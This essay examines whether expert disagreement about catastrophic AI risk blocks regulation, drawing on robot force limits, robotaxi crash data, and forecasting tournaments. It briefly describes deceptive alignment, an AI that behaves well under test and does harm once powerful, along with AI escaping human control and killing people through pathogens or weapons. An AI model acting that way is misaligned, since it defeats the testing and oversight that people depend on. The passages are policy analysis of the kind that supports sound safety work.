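# How Disagreement About Catastrophic Risk from General AI Affects the Feasibility of Regulation

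## The question and the terms it needs

Safety rules for machines usually start from an injury that someone can describe and measure. A regulator can limit how hard a robot arm may press on a worker's hand because researchers can test how much pressure a hand will bear. By contrast, experts' estimates of how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. General AI means AI systems that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT, as opposed to systems for a single use, like a chess program.

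Some politicians, investors and commentators treat that disagreement as a reason to delay regulation until the experts agree. Others do not, and some of them think that ignorance about the danger is itself a reason for certain kinds of rules. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "risk" and "feasible" each have several meanings in this debate.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

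A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a moving robot arm, a bottle of acid, or a model that can explain how to make a virus more contagious. A risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A moving robot arm is the same hazard behind a locked fence as it is beside an assembly worker, but the risk is much smaller behind the fence because the arm will almost never hit anybody.

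The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths gives an expected loss of 10,000 deaths, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance gives 100. A regulator deciding how much cost to impose on an industry would want to know which figure to use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points to a single tournament in which the higher estimates from AI experts were 100 or more times the lower estimates from specialist forecasters.

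The economist Frank Knight would have called catastrophic risk from general AI "uncertainty" rather than "risk". *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with car accidents. An insurer cannot predict whether a particular driver will crash this year, but can estimate fairly well how many drivers in ten thousand will, and can set a price. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. Regulators and AI researchers mostly ignore this distinction and say "catastrophic risk" in both cases.

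Knight also noticed that people put numbers on things they haven't measured. Someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds, expressed as so many successes in so many trials, and regards them like any other probability. Knight thought that for that one decision, it makes no practical difference whether the odds rest on measurement. So when an expert says "10 percent," it may be a measurement or a hunch, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

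Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, place catastrophic risk from general AI about as close to the unmeasurable end as a risk can be. Past tosses are a very good guide to how a coin will land. Estimates of car-accident risk might shift by 20 percent or so depending on which past data is used, which insurers can live with. Even the risk of a civilization-ending asteroid can be estimated, though nobody has seen one hit, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar cases nor a physical model to extrapolate from. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the difference is one of degree. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy, arguing that numbers let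 others keep track of who predicts well.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, goes further in the same direction. Tokson, a law professor, breaks extinction by AI into steps that each have some precedent. AI systems already beat people in narrow domains, some have already pursued goals their makers did not intend (researchers call this misalignment), and more capable species have already driven less capable ones extinct. An estimator can then multiply the steps. With each step made conditional on the one before, the calculation for this path is

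$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(C) \times P(M \mid C) \times P(E \mid C, M)$$

where C is the arrival of AI more capable than humans across the board, M is its misalignment, and E is human extinction as a result. This does produce a number, and it also shows how quickly fairly ordinary differences of opinion grow. Someone who puts every step at 50 percent gets 12.5 percent. Someone who puts every step at 10 percent gets 0.1 percent. They differ by a factor of five on each step and by a factor of 125 at the end.

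Deep uncertainty is a broader notion than Knight's. It exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model that links actions to outcomes, or the value of the outcomes. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) uses the phrase slightly more narrowly, for AI technologies whose bad outcomes have a probability and impact that nobody can calculate. General AI seems to meet the broad definition in every respect. As noted above, the probabilities are in dispute.

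People disagree about the causal model too. One example is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well under test and does harm once it has acquired enough power. People who expect superintelligent AI think such a system would defeat any test and wait to act. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release with the help of better AI. No experiment on a model will settle the dispute over values, in which some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would also prevent every future life, and others do not.

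### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, though people differ on how large the harm must be. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) uses the term to mean the risk of serious damage to human well-being across the whole world. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. General AI is a broader term that also includes systems that do many things but do some of them poorly.

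A late-2025 survey of 272 experts, reported by MIT Sloan, set a checkable threshold for catastrophe of more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. Tokson, by contrast, writes mainly about extinction.

Suppose an AI-assisted attack froze a country's payment systems for weeks, cost $150 billion and killed nobody. It would count as a catastrophe in the 2025 survey but would be nowhere near extinction. Two experts could say "20 percent" and "0.1 percent" without disagreeing, if one meant the risk of an event like this attack and the other meant the risk of human extinction. The time period matters just as much, because a harm that is unlikely within five years may be quite likely within a century. Differences in definitions and time periods probably explain some of the apparent disagreement about AI, but certainly not all of it.

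### Three senses of "feasible"

People who call a rule infeasible may mean that nobody can write it in terms an inspector could check, that no legislature or agency would adopt it, or that the authorities could not make everyone comply, including those with the most reason not to. "Developers must keep their models safe" is infeasible in the first sense because it is too vague to check. "Developers must let an outside auditor test each frontier model before release, and must send the regulator the auditor's report" is much easier to check, although someone still has to say what the auditor should test.

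A rule, such as one requiring outside audits, can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They judged a broad range of the measures technically feasible, and three stood out: third-party audits before a model's release, risk assessments before release, and the sharing of incident reports and security information.

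The prospects for adoption look much worse. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. By the end, the experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and they grew more skeptical about feasibility over the rounds. They also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

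The two results are compatible because the 76 experts judged whether audits would work as a technical measure, while the RAND panel judged whether a legal mandate was a promising way to change what developers do. I would not rely heavily on a panel of 24 people from one country who answered in the weeks around a change of administration, but its pessimism about Congress has some support in the bills that have stalled there.

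A rule can be drafted and adopted but still fail at enforcement. Some governments and researchers favor nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance by requiring a license to build or distribute it. A legislature could write such a rule and might well pass it, but *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nobody could enforce it, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, states and rich companies can easily afford training, and malicious actors can ignore the license. This objection is strongest against a rule meant to stop everyone everywhere. A license requirement that covers only a few large domestic companies would be easier to enforce.

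### The argument from disagreement

The case for waiting comes in many versions. Put as an argument with premises, it runs:

1. Experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk from general AI.
2. A workable rule needs an agreed estimate or ranking of risks.
3. Legislatures do not adopt rules without such agreement.

Therefore regulation of that risk is not feasible until experts agree.

Edesess (2026) makes roughly this argument in *We don’t know enough yet about AI to regulate it*. California's governor Gavin Newsom, Representative Zoe Lofgren and the venture capitalist Martin Casado have come close to it by asking for evidence before new rules. Tokson rejects the argument, as do Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

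Few people hold the argument in its strongest form. Casper and colleagues, who collected many of the calls for evidence, warn against treating the people who made them as a single camp. Casado wants governments to depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". Narayanan and Kapoor offer some of the best support for the first two premises but do not accept the conclusion. They oppose restrictions on AI development but want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

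Premises 2 and 3 use "feasible" in different senses: premise 2 is about whether anyone can write a workable rule, and premise 3 is about whether a legislature would adopt one. The argument does not consider enforcement, so a rule could pass both tests and still fail in practice. Either premise, together with premise 1, is enough for a version of the conclusion. A well-drafted rule that needs no risk estimate would therefore answer premise 2 but not premise 3. Pointing to a statute that passed amid disagreement does not show whether the statute works.

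There is also a small gap between premises 1 and 2. Experts who differ a hundredfold on the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic might still all rank it above AI-written spam, and premise 2 requires only an estimate or a ranking. The argument therefore works only if the disagreement extends to rankings, which it does, at least in part. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes a split between people who worry about uncontrollable AI and people who would rather act on existing harms, such as surveillance and the working conditions of data laborers. The Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, an opinion column, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and fallout anyone can measure, and says that nobody can convince everyone that the worst AI risk is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover or something else.

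People accept premise 2 for two reasons. The first is that without a probability, a regulator cannot calculate expected loss and so cannot say whether a rule is worth its cost. The second is legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. A better method for choosing without probabilities might satisfy people who are concerned with calculating expected loss, but it would do little to meet the demand for public justification.

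Support for premise 3 comes mostly from political experience. *AI as Normal Technology* recounts how California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, united its opponents in 2024. Some were companies protecting their interests, but many of the others, in the authors' experience, objected because the case for it was unconvincing to anyone who did not already share its assumptions about AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* likewise finds that policymakers tend to dismiss such risks as speculative.

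Waiting until experts agree, as the conclusion recommends, makes sense only if time will bring agreement. Sometimes it does. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. But more observation is unlikely to settle whether an analyst is right to put the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, in that research could clarify the risk. Yet they also call expert consensus on AI risk unlikely and expect the camps to stay apart because their worldviews differ. If they are right about that, "until experts agree" may mean never, and the argument for waiting is in practice an argument for leaving catastrophic risk to whatever law already exists.

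## How rules for robots and vehicles use known hazards

Machine safety rules usually limit something that somebody has measured, so it seems natural to think that a workable rule needs an agreed estimate of risk. The practice of basing limits on measurements is most developed for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people without a fence.

### A robot arm beside a worker

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella organization of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how an engineer gets approval for a robot that works beside people. If a robot arm drives screws into a metal housing while a worker loads parts at the same bench, the engineer first lists the ways the robot and worker could touch. The worker might reach in to catch a falling part or lean over to see what has jammed. The arm might swing into the worker's shoulder, or the tool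 might pin a finger against the housing.

Robots need separate limits on how hard they can bump a worker and how hard they can pin one, because a worker can recoil from a bump but not from being pinned. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots explained in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* that people can withstand much more force from a bump than from being pinned.

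For each contact on her list, the engineer looks up how much that part of the body may bear. The guide covers 29 points on the body. These are some of its limits:

| Body region | Peak pressure, clamped (N/cm²) | Force, clamped (N) | Force, brief impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
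| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | no extra allowance |

A 14-kilogram weight resting on the hand exerts about 140 newtons. The pressure limit is needed because the tip of a screwdriver does much more damage than a rubber pad pushed with the same force. No contact with the eyes or larynx is acceptable, so the engineer has to lay out the work to keep them out of the robot arm's reach.

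Next she measures the force and pressure of the arm's contact with a test device that stands in for the body part. The device has a stiff spring for a hand or a softer one for a chest, and a sensor that takes at least 1,000 readings a second. If either measurement goes over its limit, the setup fails, and she can slow the arm, round off an edge or add padding and test again. Once it passes, the company that built the system signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which machinery needs for sale in the European Union.

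The declaration covers the arm, the tool and the workpiece together. An arm alone counts only as "partly completed machinery", and Nelson Shea's example shows why. A robot may be too weak to hurt anyone by itself but become dangerous when it handles a knife. DGUV also recommends yearly inspections, and new measurements after wear, an accident or a change of program.

ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for collaborative robots, adopted these values in 2016. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates that specification, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI, the American standards body, also lists among the changes in the new edition a test method for the maximum force of one class of robot and some cybersecurity requirements.

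The limits in the table look better supported than they are. The pressure limits come from a study in Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until the pressure became painful. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three in four volunteers started to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says that volunteer studies have verified some of the values in ISO/TS 15066 and that others are unverified values from the literature.

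Regulators and engineers agreed on what they wanted to prevent and, without waiting for better data, chose limits they thought were cautious. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes what they wanted to prevent as any strain beyond the onset of pain. Even with a known hazard like this, people who accept the rule could still disagree about whether the right limit for a hand is 140 newtons or 160.

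### Safety functions that learn

All of this assumes that the machine will behave as it did in testing, which may not be true if its software keeps learning. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, addresses this problem. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves but lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Some cover older technology, like vehicle servicing lifts. A newer one covers safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, such as a camera system that learns to recognize people and stops a robot arm when someone comes close.

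The text published by the Council of the European Union (2023) explains why. Such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, and these traits "might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm". The lawmakers required an outside check because of these traits, without estimating how large the increase might be. This approach already differs from the method behind the 140-newton limit.

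The regulation also restricts self-evolving or autonomous control systems. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". It must record the data behind its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those records for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

Which systems count is less clear. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". The recitals exclude software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions. They don't settle whether a vision model counts if it learned its behavior in training but the manufacturer then froze it.

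The AI part of these rules is also unfinished. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removes machinery from most of the EU AI Act's direct scope and requires the European Commission to add matching rules to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. It does not change the January 2027 date.

### Counting crashes

A force limit is not much use for a car, which can kill a pedestrian at any normal speed. Regulators and researchers compare how many crashes automated cars and human drivers have per mile.

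Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many miles such a comparison would take. They were researchers at RAND, and began with the most favorable case, in which the automated cars never kill anyone. If $R$ is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the confidence $C$ that a fleet is at least that reliable after $n$ miles without a death is

$$C = 1 - R^n$$

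American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $R = 1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. For 95 percent confidence,

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{-2.996}{-1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles to show this with the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet that really is 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles, or 225 years, to show a statistically significant difference.

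Testers can identify an unsafe driving system in far fewer miles than they need to show that a safe one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a closed track in Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a tester would expect a crash within a few hundred miles.

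Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. This has held up, as the miles came after release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation above. It drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026, based on the year-end figure in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

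The results so far look very good for Waymo:

- Waymo's own analysis gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 percent, or about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts about 58.
- An independent study from July 2026 found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out one city as an exception.
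- An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population, and 90 percent fewer than for recent cars with driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarizes it.

The first comparison is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that outsiders can check. It doesn't settle the question about deaths, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and three crashes are too few to conclude much about either.

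Miles are an imperfect unit as well. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries may not come from better driving. But even if half of all the miles were empty and we excluded them, Waymo's injury rate would only double to 1.34, still far below 3.77.

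A vehicle with a good average safety record can also be dangerous in specific conditions. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported in November that California regulators had called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and taken them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The regulators' decision doesn't contradict Waymo's safety statistics, because the company's human benchmark covers only surface streets. Even a 95 percent reduction in crashes on city streets is weak evidence about how a car will behave in a freeway construction zone.

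### What the vehicle rules require

Nobody can show a low death rate before release, so regulators increasingly use a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a robotaxi might combine simulations, track tests, an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails, and limits on where the car may drive. Waymo says it judges readiness this way and later checks that judgment against crash statistics.

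UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. Countries that apply it approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. The UN's vehicle forum has since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, centered on the safety case.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. This standard is harder to meet than one based on the average driver. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes from the benchmark lowers the human rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raises the test distance needed from 275 million miles to about 466 million. These estimates are rough because they still count the miles that drunk drivers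 drove.

In the United States, vehicles don't need government approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterward. States decide who may run a driverless service on their roads. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report crashes of automated vehicles, including many that are too minor for a police report. The order doesn't require agreement about how dangerous the cars are, and most of the statistics above rely on these crash reports.

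### What makes a hazard easy to regulate

Numerical limits are possible for robots and cars because the two share five features. People know how the injuries happen, such as when a tool crushes a finger. Exposure can be measured in units such as miles or hours of work. Harmful events happen often enough to count, and the harm from any one of them is bounded. Finally, risk can be compared with an accepted baseline, such as the onset of pain or the record of human drivers.

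General AI lacks some of these features, but how many depends on the harm:

| Harm | Known mechanism | Unit of exposure | Repeated events | Bounded harm | Accepted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool rejects applicants unfairly | mostly | job application | yes | yes | human recruiters |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | yes | unclear | yes | not always | attacks without AI |
| AI-assisted pandemic | partly | none | no | no | disputed |
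| AI escapes human control | disputed | none | only minor incidents | no | none |

A regulator could treat the hiring tool much like a robotaxi, by counting rejections per thousand applications and comparing that rate with human recruiters' rate. People would argue about what "unfairly" means, but they already argue about that when humans do the recruiting. By contrast, the two harms at the bottom of the table, which account for much of the debate about catastrophe, have almost none of the five features.

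Exposure is hard to measure even for cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents by autonomous miles and gets 1.67 per million miles. This is close to the national figure for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the similarity because the incidents include near misses and come from many places, while the miles come only from California.

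For a general model, there isn't even a poor denominator for calculating how often incidents occur. Counting conversations would help little, because a million harmless requests for recipes are very little evidence of what happens when a trained biologist with bad intentions uses the model. Researchers can still study incidents without a denominator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, but it doesn't use mileage, so it can't show how often either kind of car crashes. Most databases of AI incidents have the same limitation.

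The lack of repeated events is a bigger problem. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe was below one in a thousand per year, a regulator would need about 3,000 years without one, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula with years in place of miles. The AI systems would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months.

Smaller incidents of AI misbehavior happen and are worth counting, but nobody can extrapolate from them to a catastrophe the way astronomers can with asteroids.

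Unbounded harm also rules out learning after release, which the robotaxi evidence depends on. A crash may kill several people, but the company can then take the cars off the road and fix the software. If the first serious failure could kill millions, regulators can't let it happen in order to measure the failure rate.

### Rules that do without the numbers

Regulation may not need all five features, since the US regulated nuclear power without at least two of them. A reactor accident can do enormous harm, and there were almost no accidents to count when the government began licensing commercial reactors around 1960. It did not publish its first thorough estimate of the probability of a severe accident, the Reactor Safety Study, until 1975. In the meantime, regulators required containment buildings and backup cooling because they understood how a reactor core could overheat. Knowing the mechanism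 of a hazard may therefore make up for missing statistics. This is encouraging for rules about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but less so for rules about loss of control, because experts disagree about the mechanism.

Robot rules also contain many duties that don't depend on a measured risk. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, however likely or unlikely it is to be needed, and requires manufacturers to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. DGUV lists psychological strain among the hazards of working beside a robot and expects employers to assess it, even though DGUV has no limit value for it.

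This is a problem for premise 2 of the argument from disagreement, which holds that a workable rule needs an agreed estimate or ranking of risks. A force limit of 140 newtons does need something like that, but a requirement to install a stop button and keep records needs only agreement that something could go wrong. Whether a stop button would work on a frontier model is a separate and much harder question.

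The US Congress has moved very slowly on automated vehicle legislation, even though the hazard is well understood. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. A companion bill passed committee in the Senate but never received a floor vote, and later attempts have run into many of the same disputes.

Hardly anyone involved disputed that cars kill people or how they do it. The disagreements were about whether federal law should override state rules, whether injured passengers could sue or would have to go to private arbitration, and how many vehicles each company could exempt from existing standards. The bills excluded trucks after unions objected on behalf of drivers. Legislation was also less urgent because companies could already put driverless cars on the road in states that allowed them.

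Safety was part of the dispute, since several senators thought the bills let companies deploy cars without enough proof that they were safe. But the dispute over proof was connected to others over money, jobs and jurisdiction. So agreement about a hazard isn't enough to get a law through Congress, and when an AI bill stalls, disagreement about catastrophic risk may not be the reason, or at least not the main one.

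### When a general model controls the robot

Suppose a hotel replaces a fixed kitchen machine with a robot that takes spoken instructions through a general AI model. Much of the method for the screwdriving arm still works, because a force of 140 newtons hurts a hand just as much whether a fixed program or a language model produced the movement. An engineer can give the robot a separate controller that caps its force, speed and reach, and that the model cannot change.

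The engineer could list the ways a screwdriving arm might touch a worker, but she can't list all the hazards of a kitchen robot because she can't predict everything hotel staff might ask it to do. Many of the dangers don't involve contact with the robot. It might mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, leave the gas on, or serve peanuts to a guest with an allergy. It could do any of these with slow, gentle movements, and its force sensors would record nothing unusual.

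The Machinery Regulation's phrase "defined task and movement space" fits this robot only halfway. The movement space is easy to define, since it is the kitchen. The task is harder. "Help in the kitchen" is a definition of a sort, but it rules out almost nothing, and a list of twenty permitted tasks would throw away most of the reason for using a general model. DGUV's advice to measure again after a change of program has a similar problem, because for this robot nearly every new instruction works like a new program. (DGUV wrote its guide for industrial robots and left service and household robots out.)

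The robot might not need an outside assessor for its AI, either. That requirement covers machine learning that performs a safety function, so the general model would seem to fall outside it if the model only plans the work and an ordinary controller handles stopping and force limits. This division is probably good engineering, since the part that protects people stays simple and testable. But nobody independent would have to examine the model that determines whether the robot picks up the bleach.

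Robots that run on the same model can also fail in the same way. A bad update could by the next morning affect every hotel that has installed it, whereas a worn joint affects only one arm. Waymo's freeway problem was a shared fault, and the company responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere. Such faults are easier to fix once noticed, but a regulator learns less from 10,000 robots running one model than from 10,000 independent machines.

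Still, the harms in the kitchen would mostly be burns, cuts, poisonings and fires, which hospitals and insurers already record. A regulator could allow a few hundred of these robots, require reports of every incident, and compare the injury rate per thousand hours with the rate in kitchens staffed only by people. This approach won't work for the risk that the same model helps someone make a pathogen, because a regulator can't run a small trial to measure how often that causes an outbreak.

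## What experts disagree about, and by how much

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety for more than a decade, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites these estimates to show how far apart prominent researchers are.

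So the first premise of the argument from disagreement, that experts disagree widely, looks easy to accept. But people who give different numbers may be disagreeing about several things:

- how likely a catastrophe is
- how AI would cause it
- when it would happen
- how bad an event must be to count
- whether rules would make it less likely
- whether it deserves attention ahead of other harms

Evidence can settle only some of these disputes.

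### Which disputes research can settle

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a way to sort such disputes in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They asked whether knowledge about a risk is certain, and whether consent is complete, meaning that people agree on which outcomes they want. The answers make a grid:

| | Consent complete | Consent contested |
|---|---|---|
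| **Knowledge certain** | A technical problem, which calculation can solve | A disagreement, which takes discussion or coercion |
| **Knowledge uncertain** | A lack of information, which research can fix | A lack of both knowledge and consent, with no known solution |

Douglas and Wildavsky sort risk problems by how much people know about the risk and whether they agree on what they want. Once people agree that a robot should not hurt a worker's hand, setting the force limit is close to calculation. Traffic engineers know roughly how many more people die when a speed limit goes up, but drivers still disagree about whether the saved time is worth it. Everyone wanted the asteroid YR4 to miss, and they only needed better observations. For problems where knowledge is uncertain and people also disagree about what they want, Douglas and Wildavsky wrote a question mark in place of a solution.

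Disagreement about catastrophic risk from general AI as a whole involves both uncertain facts and conflicting values, but some of the individual disputes are mainly about one or the other. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so a dispute about the probability of extinction comes mostly from a lack of information. A dispute about whether extinction matters more than mass unemployment is about values, and would remain even if everyone knew both probabilities.

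### How likely, and how soon

The best-known attempt to measure the gap is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

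| Outcome caused by AI | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

The ratio falls as the date moves further away, which suggests that the two groups disagree a good deal about timing. A follow-up survey supports this. The superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and the AI experts had put it at 2 percent. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070, they raised their estimates to 1 percent and 6 percent. On the same assumption, they put the chance of extinction by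 2200 at 3 percent and 7 percent. The gap shrank from about ninefold to a little over twofold, although the follow-up used a looser definition of extinction.

Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's extinction questions. Medians also do not show the spread within each group, which Narayanan and Kapoor's hundredfold figure includes.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes a Forecasting Research Institute project (full report: *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) that brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. The project found them through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat.

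The concerned and skeptical groups forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. This category is broader than extinction because it includes a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years (Matthews 2024). By the end of the exercise, the concerned group's median forecast was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. The organizers recruited from two opposing camps, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many experts hold either view.

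The camps were much closer on some related questions. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned saw a 40 percent chance.

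The concerned and skeptical groups mostly disagreed about the pace. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A legislator who trusts the skeptics could conclude that there are centuries left to regulate, though many of the skeptics considered even their own low risk forecasts worryingly high.

### How it would happen

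Tournament forecasters who argued for low risk estimates often reasoned that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little from the great effort of killing them, and that people would defend themselves. Forecasters who argued for higher estimates listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways an AI could kill people, and noted that it might need to succeed only once.

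The 2023 project traced much of the gap between its groups to different expectations about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

They also reasoned from different parts of history. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are fair generalizations, and it's hard to think of an experiment we could use to choose between them.

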